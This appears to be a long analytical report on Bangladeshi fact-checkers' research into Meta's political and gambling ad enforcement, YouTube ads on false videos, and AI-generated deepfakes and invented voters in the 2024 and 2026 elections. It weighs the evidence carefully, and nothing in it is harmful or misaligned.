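The two kinds of error occur together partly because political ads are rare. Bouchaud said in CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe’s social networks* that about 98% of the 30 million ads were commercial and that Meta had missed 95% of the remaining 600,000. By those figures, Meta would have caught about 30,000. If it had also wrongly flagged just 0.15% of the commercial ads, or about 44,000, then about 60% of its flags would have been wrong. The rarity of political ads also affects the researchers' model, since a small error rate on commercial ads would inflate their count of political ads and make Meta's detection look worse than it is.

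Bangladesh's 25% and Europe's 60% measure different things, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean a better result. The European figure covers only undeclared ads that Meta itself had flagged, while the Bangladeshi sample came from pages' archived ads and could include ads that advertisers had declared.

### Chowdhury's case for disclosure

Chowdhury said it was natural for parties to spend money to reach voters, but that people "must know who is spending" to make informed decisions. He told Prothom Alo that the platform was responsible for ensuring this. He also argued that public data would help the Election Commission and election watchdogs monitor paid campaigns and notice candidates who spread disinformation or hate speech.

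The study's spending figures support him. The researchers found more advertising overall for the government and the ruling Awami League than for the opposition BNP, because politicians and many lesser-known pages were paying for it. The junior minister for information technology alone had spent $7,544. The BNP's two main pages had spent $15,984 and the Awami League's own page $2,856, so a voter who looked only at these pages would have thought the BNP was far ahead. A BNP leader, Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, said that his party relied on Facebook because the government controlled the media.

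The study recommended that:

- the Election Commission or the government require all social media platforms to publish data on political ads in Bangladesh, and decide what they must disclose and how;
- platforms regularly audit the keywords they use to classify ads, with Bangladesh in mind;
- platforms, regulators and others work together more closely on oversight.

Meta did not comment on the research, according to Prothom Alo's *'Ghost' political adverts*, an editorial on the findings.

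There is a strong case for naming the people who pay for a party's advertisements, but publishing their full addresses is harder to justify. Critics in Bangladesh faced prosecution and organised harassment, so an independent activist had good reason to give only a district. Meta could check the full address and publish only part of it, and voters would still see who had paid.

Regulation can also backfire. Meta responded to stricter EU rules on political advertising by ending political, electoral and social issue ads there from October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), it blamed operational difficulties and legal uncertainty. Enforcing the ban still depends on detecting political ads. EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* describes 94 ads for AI-generated videos attacking Hungary's opposition leader between October 2025 and February 2026. Meta labelled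 89 of them political, but only after the group behind them had spent at least €148,360. Bangladesh, a much smaller advertising market, would have less leverage than the EU if Meta threatened to leave.

Bangladesh has so far put new duties on candidates. A 2025 code of conduct requires them to register their social media accounts with election officials and include online advertising in their expense reports. The Election Commission's unit for monitoring expenses was not yet fully working in January 2026. Prothom Alo's *BNP spends Tk 3.7m on Facebook campaigning, Jamaat Tk 1.3m* reported $52,411 in declared spending by 112 pages in the 30 days to 23 January. The newspaper could count this spending only because Meta publishes the data. In September 2025, Google and YouTube published nothing comparable for Bangladesh, and TikTok did not allow political ads.

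### The student election and the 2026 campaign

The first of Dismislab's two election studies concerned the September 2025 student union vote at Dhaka University, which many people saw as a rehearsal for the national vote. For *Meta failed to identify 25 percent of political ads*, Abrar searched the Ad Library for the union's initials two days before the vote and found 231 campaign ads. Of these, 66% carried a disclaimer, Meta had removed 9% for lacking one, and 25% were running without one. Meta removed two ads by one candidate for general secretary but left up five undeclared ads for a rival. Hossain, whom Abrar interviewed, considered this unfair because an ad that Meta flags takes longer to approve and reaches fewer people.

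It is debatable whether a student election should count as political, but Meta's rule covers "any election". Abrar found that the company had removed undeclared ads for student elections in India, Nepal, Sri Lanka and the United States.

Abrar's method comes closer than the 2023 search to measuring the share of political ads that Meta missed, because he also counted the ads that Meta handled correctly. The percentages imply about 152 labelled ads, 21 removed and 58 missed. If advertisers volunteered the information for every labelled ad, Meta had 79 undeclared ads to find and missed 73% of them. If Meta prompted all 152 disclaimers, it had 231 to find and missed 25%. Either figure may be too low, because missed ads that had stopped running before the day of the search were no longer in the archive.

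Before the February 2026 parliamentary election, Abrar's *Undetected political ads slip through Meta's system as Bangladesh heads for elections* examined 502 ads from 7 to 12 December 2025 that named parties or leaders. Meta had failed to classify at least 41 of them (8%) as political, including one from the official page of a senior BNP candidate that urged people to vote for "the right leadership". The drop from 25% to 8% does not show that Meta improved, because Abrar used different search terms and the elections were very different.

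Abrar also found 42 unclassified ads for goods such as hoodies and books that carried party names or logos. Meta generally exempts product ads from its social issue rules, but not when the product refers to a party or politician. It had removed one ad for BNP hoodies but left up another for hoodies with the logo of the party's youth wing. The unclassified ads included ads for books from the syllabus of Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party, although Meta had treated ordinary textbooks as political in 2023.

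Looking at the type of page would not solve the problem. In May 2025 Abrar found 55 ads on 47 pages that used a slogan about keeping the interim leader, Muhammad Yunus, in power for five years, mostly to collect likes. One page belonged to a restaurant, and nearly 90% of the pages had no other political content in their latest 20 posts.

Meta now requires advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made media in political ads, and since 1 June 2026 it has used software to detect such media. Before that, Islam, a Dismislab researcher, found unlabelled AI videos during an election campaign.

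### Gambling ads

Meta bans gambling ads aimed at Bangladesh, with or without a disclaimer. Yet in *Thousands of gambling ads target Bangladeshi audience on Meta Platforms violating rules*, Aman and Abrar found more than 4,000 running on 30 March 2024. About 50 used doctored pictures or videos of celebrities or the logos of television channels. In one, the advertisers had replaced the sound of a furniture commercial featuring the cricketer Shakib Al Hasan with praise for a betting site.

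Aman and Abrar estimated that such ads were worth about $1.5 million a year to Meta, assuming that each cost a dollar a day and that the number of ads stayed the same all year. They called this a "guesstimate" and thought it was low, because they had searched only for certain Bangla phrases. But they counted the ads on a single day in the cricket betting season, which is weak evidence for a whole year.

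In *Gambling ads persist on Meta, now boosted by AI videos*, Abrar (2025) reported finding 4,161 ads on 225 pages on 12 August 2025. The problem had persisted, but because the keywords had changed, comparing the two totals can't establish whether it had grown. The ads now included AI-generated videos. Abrar identified 46, at least 14 of which appeared in more than one ad. In one, a mother begs a doctor to operate on her son, and gambling winnings then pay the bill. In another, a judge calls a gambler an "income genius" and asks for the link.

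Two pages, with at least 1,379 and 1,265 ads, accounted for almost two-thirds of the total. Meta could have removed most of the ads in Abrar's search by checking those two pages, without recognising AI video.

### Advertising on false YouTube videos

Dismislab has also studied ordinary advertising on YouTube videos that contain false claims. In *Misinformation on YouTube*, published in July 2024, Raso started from 2,042 fact-checks by seven organisations and found 700 videos repeating the false claims. Das analysed the data, and Hossain reviewed the study.

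The team watched every video twice. Of the 558 full-length ones, 165, or about 30%, showed ads, for 83 brands in all. The researchers reported all 700 videos to YouTube, which removed 22 and put age restrictions on three. YouTube bans only some kinds of misinformation, so some of the other videos may not have broken its rules, but Raso identified clear breaches that it left up, including faked reports of the prime minister's death.

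Commenting on the study in Prothom Alo's *YouTube profits from misinformation*, Chowdhury urged advertisers to take more care over where their ads appear and to speak up about it. Advertisers have more influence over YouTube than fact-checkers do, but several told the researchers that they could not be selective about placements without losing reach.

In spring 2025, Toma's *YouTube fuels fake talk show boom as real voices lose ground* examined 288 doctored talk-show videos that 29 channels had posted in one week. About 90% carried ads, about three times the share in Raso's study, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Toma looked for an advertising marker in each page's code, a method that Raso's team had avoided because it gave inconsistent results, and the two studies covered different kinds of video. Neither method shows whether the uploader received any money.

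### Politicians in Meta's payment programme

Meta pays selected creators for popular content through Content Monetization, an invitation-only programme whose rules exclude political parties, candidates and elected officials. Meta publishes a list of enrolled accounts, and What To Fix, where Chowdhury sits on the supervisory board, has kept copies going back six years. What To Fix's *How Facebook Monetizes Political Parties* (2025) reported that the BNP's verified page, with 3.9 million followers, had joined Meta's payment schemes as early as July 2021 and was still enrolled in November 2025.

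In *Meta bars elected officials from earning, but 13 Bangladeshi MPs can monetize*, Das compared Meta's list with the winners of the February 2026 election and used What To Fix's archive to see when each account had joined. He found 13 verified accounts belonging to members of parliament, including three ministers. Seven of the members were from the BNP, five were from Jamaat-e-Islami and one was independent. Das saw ads on videos from 12 of the 13 accounts. An enrolled account can earn money but may not have done so, and one of the members, Shafiqul Islam, said that as far as he knew he earned nothing from Facebook.

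Another member, Hasnat Abdullah, had shown television viewers in March that his account had earned $129 in two days. Meta could enforce the rule when it identified a politician. It removed Abdullah's account from the programme in April, although two other pages connected with him were on the list later that month. It had also suspended payments to one candidate, Meghna Alam, in January and restored them three days after the vote.

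Das separately counted 22 unverified accounts in the names of members and ministers, because anyone can open an account in a politician's name. However, all 22 appeared in account details submitted to election officials, and ten had run political ads on Facebook. Meta therefore had its own evidence that those ten were political, but when Das checked, they were still enrolled in a programme that excludes politicians.

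Chowdhury sits on the board of What To Fix, but Das's finding depends on the group's archive mainly for the dates, since anyone can search Meta's current list. Das argued that the payments create a conflict of interest because members of parliament may have to regulate the company that pays them. Shafiqul Islam replied that politicians were citizens and should have the same opportunities as everyone else. Das asked Meta to comment, but his article includes no reply from the company.

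## AI-generated content in the elections of 2024 and 2026

A few weeks before the January 2024 election, Chowdhury told the Financial Times that AI-generated disinformation in Bangladesh was "still at an experimentation level". He said in Parkin's *Deepfakes for $24 a month* (2023) that people still made most false content with ordinary photo and video editors. In February 2026, days before the next parliamentary election, he told the news agency AFP that he was noticing "a huge amount of fake information compared to other times" and that free AI tools had made sophisticated fakes easier to create. Malay Mail published the AFP report as *Coordinated Indian AI disinformation, including ‘Hindu genocide’ claims, threatens Bangladesh elections* (2026).

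Both descriptions were reasonable when he gave them. Between 2024 and 2026, AI video went from a novelty to a routine campaign tool, although most of the false claims that fact-checkers examined in 2026 still did not involve AI.

### Cheap avatars in 2023

Parkin described several AI deepfakes that pro-government outlets and influencers had promoted. In one, a news anchor accused American diplomats of interfering in Bangladeshi elections. The anchor was "Edward", a stock character from HeyGen, a Los Angeles company that let customers make such clips for as little as $24 a month. A Facebook video appeared to show Tarique Rahman, then the exiled leader of the BNP, suggesting that the party keep quiet about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States. Such a remark could have ruined a politician in Bangladesh, a Muslim-majority country with strong sympathy for the Palestinians. Another fake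 showed the leader of the BNP's youth wing lying about his age.

Chowdhury was less worried about these videos than about what would happen when people could produce misinformation and disinformation "at a mass scale". He also said a platform's attention to a country "depends on how important it is as a market". A BNP official complained that Meta mostly ignored the party's requests to remove such content, and Meta took down the Gaza video only after the Financial Times asked about it. Both facts fit Chowdhury's explanation but do not prove it, since Meta may also be slow to respond to parties in richer countries.

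### Two candidates who had not withdrawn

On polling day, 7 January 2024, a video circulated on Facebook that seemed to show Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate in Gaibandha-1, pulling out of the race. In the video, she asked her supporters to vote for Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party, who had last held the seat. The Awami League had withdrawn its candidate there under an agreement with that party.

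Nigar had not withdrawn from the election. In *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, Raso explained how Dismislab recognised the fake video. The lips did not match the words, the voice did not resemble hers, and the picture came from her Facebook profile. She was also visiting polling centres that day, and her two genuine pages had posted denials.

An almost identical video targeted Beauty Begum, an independent candidate in Bogura-2. *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* (Aman, 2024) reports that the makers animated still photographs of both women and added computer-generated voices. A different page spread each video, but both pages had opened on the same day and the scripts were very similar. The same people probably made both videos, though nothing in the videos or the pages identifies them. The Indian fact-checking site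 BOOM dates the videos to the eve of the vote, so they may have appeared that evening and spread the next day.

Nigar won, and Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes. A false withdrawal could have changed a result that close, but nobody knows how many of Begum's supporters saw the video, believed it and changed their vote. Aman took comments such as "Good news" as a sign that many viewers were fooled. But comments are weak evidence because they may come from fake accounts. Later that year, Aman's own team exposed more than a thousand such accounts posting political comments on Facebook.

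Aman concluded that AI disinformation was not widespread in the 2024 election. Chowdhury had said the same a month earlier. The tactic reappeared on polling day in 2026, when AI videos showed two independent candidates, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur and Samiran Dewan, withdrawing in favour of rivals.

### The invented voters of 2026

By then, the makers of political videos could invent a voter with a market stall and a regional accent to endorse a party, and no longer needed a real person's face.

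Jago News' *Humans who never lived now shape public opinion in Bangladesh’s politics* describes how Dismislab traced one source of such videos, a Facebook page that had changed its name several times before becoming "Uttar Banga Television". The page had once posted charity appeals. On 15 December 2025, days after the election schedule was announced, it posted its first AI political video, in which an elderly woman declared her support for Jamaat-e-Islami. At least 35 similar videos appeared there that month. The most popular, of a fruit seller talking politics beside his cart, drew over eight million views.

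The researchers looked for errors such as eyes that never blinked, fingers that bent the wrong way and signboards in meaningless Bangla. They also used SynthID, Google's tool for detecting the invisible watermark that its AI products add to their output. The watermark is strong evidence that a video came from Google's tools, but a video without it may still be AI-generated, because the maker may have used another company's product.

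Some of the characters were Hindus who rejected the BNP and promised to vote for Jamaat. Another was a one-armed woman who said BNP leaders had taken her money for a disability card but never given her the card. She closely resembled a garment worker who had lost an arm in the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse, according to Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*. The video had nearly a million views within about a week.

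Dismislab then looked beyond this page. For *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Abrar and Islam studied 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI videos, along with their linked YouTube and TikTok accounts. They collected every video the pages and profiles posted from 1 to 15 January 2026 and kept the ones made with AI.

| Platform | AI videos | Share without an AI label | Number it implies |
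|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 576 | 60% | about 346 |
| YouTube | 181 | 94.48% | 171 |
| TikTok | 50 | 100% | 50 |

An AI label tells viewers that AI made or altered the content. On Facebook, these labels appeared only in the main app, so people using a computer or Facebook Lite, a version of the app for basic phones and slow connections, did not see them. The 60% figure therefore understates how often viewers watched an AI video without a warning.

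Supporters of both main parties used AI-generated videos of invented people. Pro-BNP videos showed children praising Tarique Rahman, and pro-Jamaat videos showed police officers. Bangladesh had not banned AI from campaigning, and ordinary party advertisements also use fictional people. The videos were deceptive mainly because they presented scripted characters as real citizens filmed by chance.

### What the counts measure

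The figure of about 800 videos in the January study is the number of uploads, which total 807 across the three platforms. Some videos appeared on more than one platform, so the number of different videos was smaller. Some were not about the election. Abrar and Islam chose pages that posted AI videos, so the study can show how well platforms label such content but not how common it is.

Dismislab based its yearly figure on 5,706 reports by nine fact-checking organisations (Raso, 2026, *The rise of AI, familiar faces in disinformation headlines*). After combining reports on the same claim, it had 4,131 different claims, of which 417, or 10%, involved AI. *2026 election misinformation trends* (Raso, 2026), a later analysis of political claims around the vote, used the same nine organisations and found that 150 of 1,185 claims, or nearly 13%, involved AI. The European Union funded the later analysis.

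The Election Commission's figure is far larger. DigiBanglaTech's *EC Detects 86,000 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls* (2026) reported that the Commission had used eMonitor+, a United Nations Development Programme monitoring platform, to find 86,000 pieces of AI-generated misinformation, 36,000 of them classed as violent or hateful.

| Source | Period | Unit | AI content |
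|---|---|---|---|
| Raso, review of 2025 | January to December 2025 | Different false claims that fact-checkers examined | 417 |
| Raso, election analysis | 11 December 2025 to 20 February 2026 | Different political claims that fact-checkers examined | 150 |
| Abrar and Islam | 1 to 15 January 2026 | Uploads from selected accounts | 807 |
| Election Commission, in DigiBanglaTech | 11 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 | Items found by automated monitoring | 86,000 |

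If 5,000 accounts post the same fake video, fact-checkers count one claim, while a monitoring system may count 5,000 items. Repetition could therefore explain much of the gap between 150 and 86,000. But the Commission did not explain what it counted as an item or how it decided which items were AI-generated. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, founder of the Tech Global Institute and a former Meta executive, had told Parkin that commercial detection tools were particularly poor with languages other than English, so the Commission's total may contain many errors. The total also apparently leaves out YouTube and TikTok, since Facebook and X account for all the items.

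The fact-checkers probably missed a lot of AI-generated content. Their 10% is a share of the claims they chose to examine, not of the false content people see. When an invented grandmother says she likes Jamaat, the only thing they can check is whether she is real. The small group of accounts in the January study uploaded 807 AI videos in two weeks, more than five times the number of AI cases that nine organisations recorded in over ten weeks.

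The share may also have risen during 2026. *Words Before the Vote*, an essay by the Bangladeshi consultancy Innovision, cites a count by Insights Bangladesh in which 416 of 2,402 cases between January and April, or 17%, involved AI. But that count may have used different rules, so the rise from 10% is uncertain.

More than half of the election claims in Raso's analysis were graphic cards that imitated a news outlet's design, often with an invented quotation. These are cheapfakes, misleading media that need only simple editing or a false caption. In the last 48 hours before voting, fact-checkers recorded 95 false election claims, the sharpest surge of the campaign, but only 11 AI cases. Raso suggested that short rumours were quicker to produce than synthetic video. Chowdhury's 2023 remark that most fakes came from conventional tools was therefore still true of the fact-checked claims in 2026,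 even though there was far more AI content.

None of these figures measures an effect on votes, since a view may come from a child, someone abroad or a repeat viewer. Sumon Rahman, a media scholar at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh, told Abrar and Islam that the videos would undoubtedly influence voters because people readily believe bad things about the other side. That is plausible, but Prothom Alo noted in January that nobody had researched how many viewers believed the videos.

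The election result also does not show whether AI content affected voters. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) reports a separate study of 72 AI cases, 47 of them aimed at the BNP. The party still won by a landslide. The attacks may have failed, or the BNP might have won by more without them. Its opponents may also have attacked it most because it was ahead. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare voters who saw the videos with similar voters who did not.

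### Political and paid spreaders

In Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more*, published in January 2026, Chowdhury broadly divided people who spread disinformation into those with a political or ideological motive and those who do it for money. He said the observable patterns made it reasonable to suspect that political forces were behind the first group. He also said that the accounts and pages involved were not difficult to find, but that fact-checkers could not carry out the investigations needed to discover who was behind them.

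Raso's review of 2025 supports the distinction. The researchers identified the accounts that appeared most often among more than 22,000 posts that fact-checkers had cited. The top five on Facebook all promoted the Awami League, while the top five on YouTube all earned money from their videos, spread falsehoods about every party and presented themselves as news channels.

Political and financial motives can overlap. An administrator who ran three of the pages in the January study told Abrar and Islam that he or she made AI videos in the hope of seeing an Islamic party in power. The administrator denied a direct financial motive but acknowledged that the pages brought in money.

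The Awami League accounts illustrate Chowdhury's point about hidden backers. The most frequently cited account used the name of a local branch of the party's youth wing, but its web address contained a common woman's name. The account could belong to the branch, a lone supporter or someone impersonating either. Dismislab also knew that seven people in Bangladesh ran Uttar Banga Television, but not who they were. Platforms hold login and payment records that could help identify such people, and the police can ask for them, but fact-checkers lack access to these records and have no power to demand them.

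The US-based Center for the Study of Organized Hate tracked more than 700,000 posts on X alleging a "Hindu genocide" in Bangladesh and traced over 90% of that content to India. AFP reported no evidence that the Indian government had organised the posts. The 90% figure covers only those posts, although an AFP photo caption applied it to all disinformation about Bangladesh.

### A forum of fact-checkers and journalists

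Digitally Right set out its election proposals on 2 November 2025 in "Tackling Election Disinformation in Bangladesh". The Asia Foundation supported the study with money from the British government. Chowdhury took part in the launch, and his colleague Titir Abdullah presented the findings.

Digitally Right's main proposal was a non-partisan forum where fact-checkers and journalists would work together against false content. It also wanted better training and closer cooperation with election observers. According to DigiBangla Tech, the researchers counted only 40 to 50 fact-checkers working for institutions in a country of more than 170 million people. Most news outlets had no verification team.

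A forum could reduce duplication. The nine organisations in Raso's review published 5,706 reports on 4,131 claims in 2025, so more than a quarter of their reports covered a claim that another report had already covered. It could also help newsrooms avoid spreading fakes. When Tarique Rahman returned to Bangladesh that December, two outlets published AI-generated images as photographs of the event. But a forum would give its members no more power to identify who is behind an account, and it would need the trust of parties that routinely accuse the media of bias.

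Similar cooperation did develop. The European Union's observers described fact-checkers working with established media to reach more people, though they did not mention a forum like the one Digitally Right had proposed. Dhaka Tribune (2026) reported that Digitally Right and UNESCO held a workshop in January 2026 for more than 20 civil society organisations, at which Meta and TikTok explained their moderation and reporting systems. Before local elections due to begin in October 2026, Innovision judged that the country's fact-checking capacity had not grown meaningfully since the February vote.

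On 6 December 2025, Chowdhury presented a Digitally Right survey of 201 journalists in 19 districts. DigiBanglaTech's *Survey Warns of Rising Physical and Digital Threats for Journalists* (2025) reports that about 75% thought disinformation campaigns could target them or their outlets, and 89% feared physical attack while covering the election. The survey did not measure how often attacks occur, but the fear was well founded. On 18 December, mobs attacked the offices of Prothom Alo and The Daily Star after months of online threats.

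Abdullah warned that the authorities were drafting election rules hastily, with vague definitions that they could use against legitimate criticism. This was the closest Digitally Right came to taking a position on regulating AI in the campaign. Chowdhury described the threat and its causes but did not propose an AI law.

### When politicians call real footage fake

Diya thought the fakes were the smaller danger. She told Parkin that politicians could use the possibility of a deepfake to dismiss genuine evidence against them. She cited an Indian politician who said a leaked recording, in which he allegedly discussed corruption in his party, was fake. Fact-checkers rejected his claim.

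By late 2025, Sumon Rahman was describing the same habit in Bangladesh, saying in The Business Standard's *Is Bangladesh prepared for AI-generated info wars in upcoming elections?* that people were labelling politically inconvenient images and news as AI. He gave no specific case, and Dismislab's AI counts don't measure how often this happens. Diya may be right that it is the greater threat, but there is much less evidence of it in Bangladesh than of the fakes.

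False claims that a real recording is AI-generated are hard to disprove. A visible error or a watermark can expose an AI video, but the absence of both does not prove that a recording is genuine. To prove that, a fact-checker may need the original file, a witness or other footage of the same event. Publicity about deepfakes can make the problem worse by making politicians' denials more believable. Chowdhury's warnings and Diya's are compatible, because real recordings become easier to deny as convincing fakes become more common.

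### The authorities and the platforms

The 2026 election rules banned using AI with "dishonest intent" and sharing false content to mislead voters. An Election Commission official told Abrar and Islam that dishonest intent mainly meant spreading false information. Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, found the law unclear and wanted the Commission to require labels. A labeling requirement would be narrower than a ban on misleading content and would leave officials less room to punish criticism.

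Enforcement was weak. The chief election commissioner promised legal action on 12 December, but more than a month later Prothom Alo knew of no action against anyone. The government had opened four email addresses and a hotline for complaints. The army publicly warned about AI videos on 14 January, yet a fake soldier's appeal for votes was still online four days later, with over a million views. But with help from the government's telecommunications monitoring centre, the Commission got fake Facebook accounts in the names of two of its own members closed within 24 hours.

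The EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026) judged the election credible but the platforms' response insufficient. Meta, with more than 73 million users in the country, had no dedicated election centre and worked with only three fact-checking organisations. Google offered no support specific to Bangladesh. TikTok had a formal agreement with the Election Commission and an election information centre in its app. The Election Commission's spokesman told AFP that the commission was also working with Meta.

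Amnesty International wrote to Meta two days before the vote to ask how it was assessing the risks to minorities and how many Bangla-language moderators it had. Meta replied that it could not answer within the two weeks allowed, according to *Bangladesh: Meta’s content moderation delays risk fuelling real-world violence* (2026).

This record partly supports what Chowdhury said in 2023 about platforms and markets. Meta did little for Bangladesh, which has many users but brings in less advertising money per user than rich countries. But TikTok faced the same market and made an agreement with the Commission. The agreement did not guarantee enforcement, since none of the 50 TikTok videos in the January study carried an AI label. Outsiders still had to find such failures by checking videos one at a time, more than five years after Chowdhury's 2020 study called for independent audits of Facebook's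 moderation systems.
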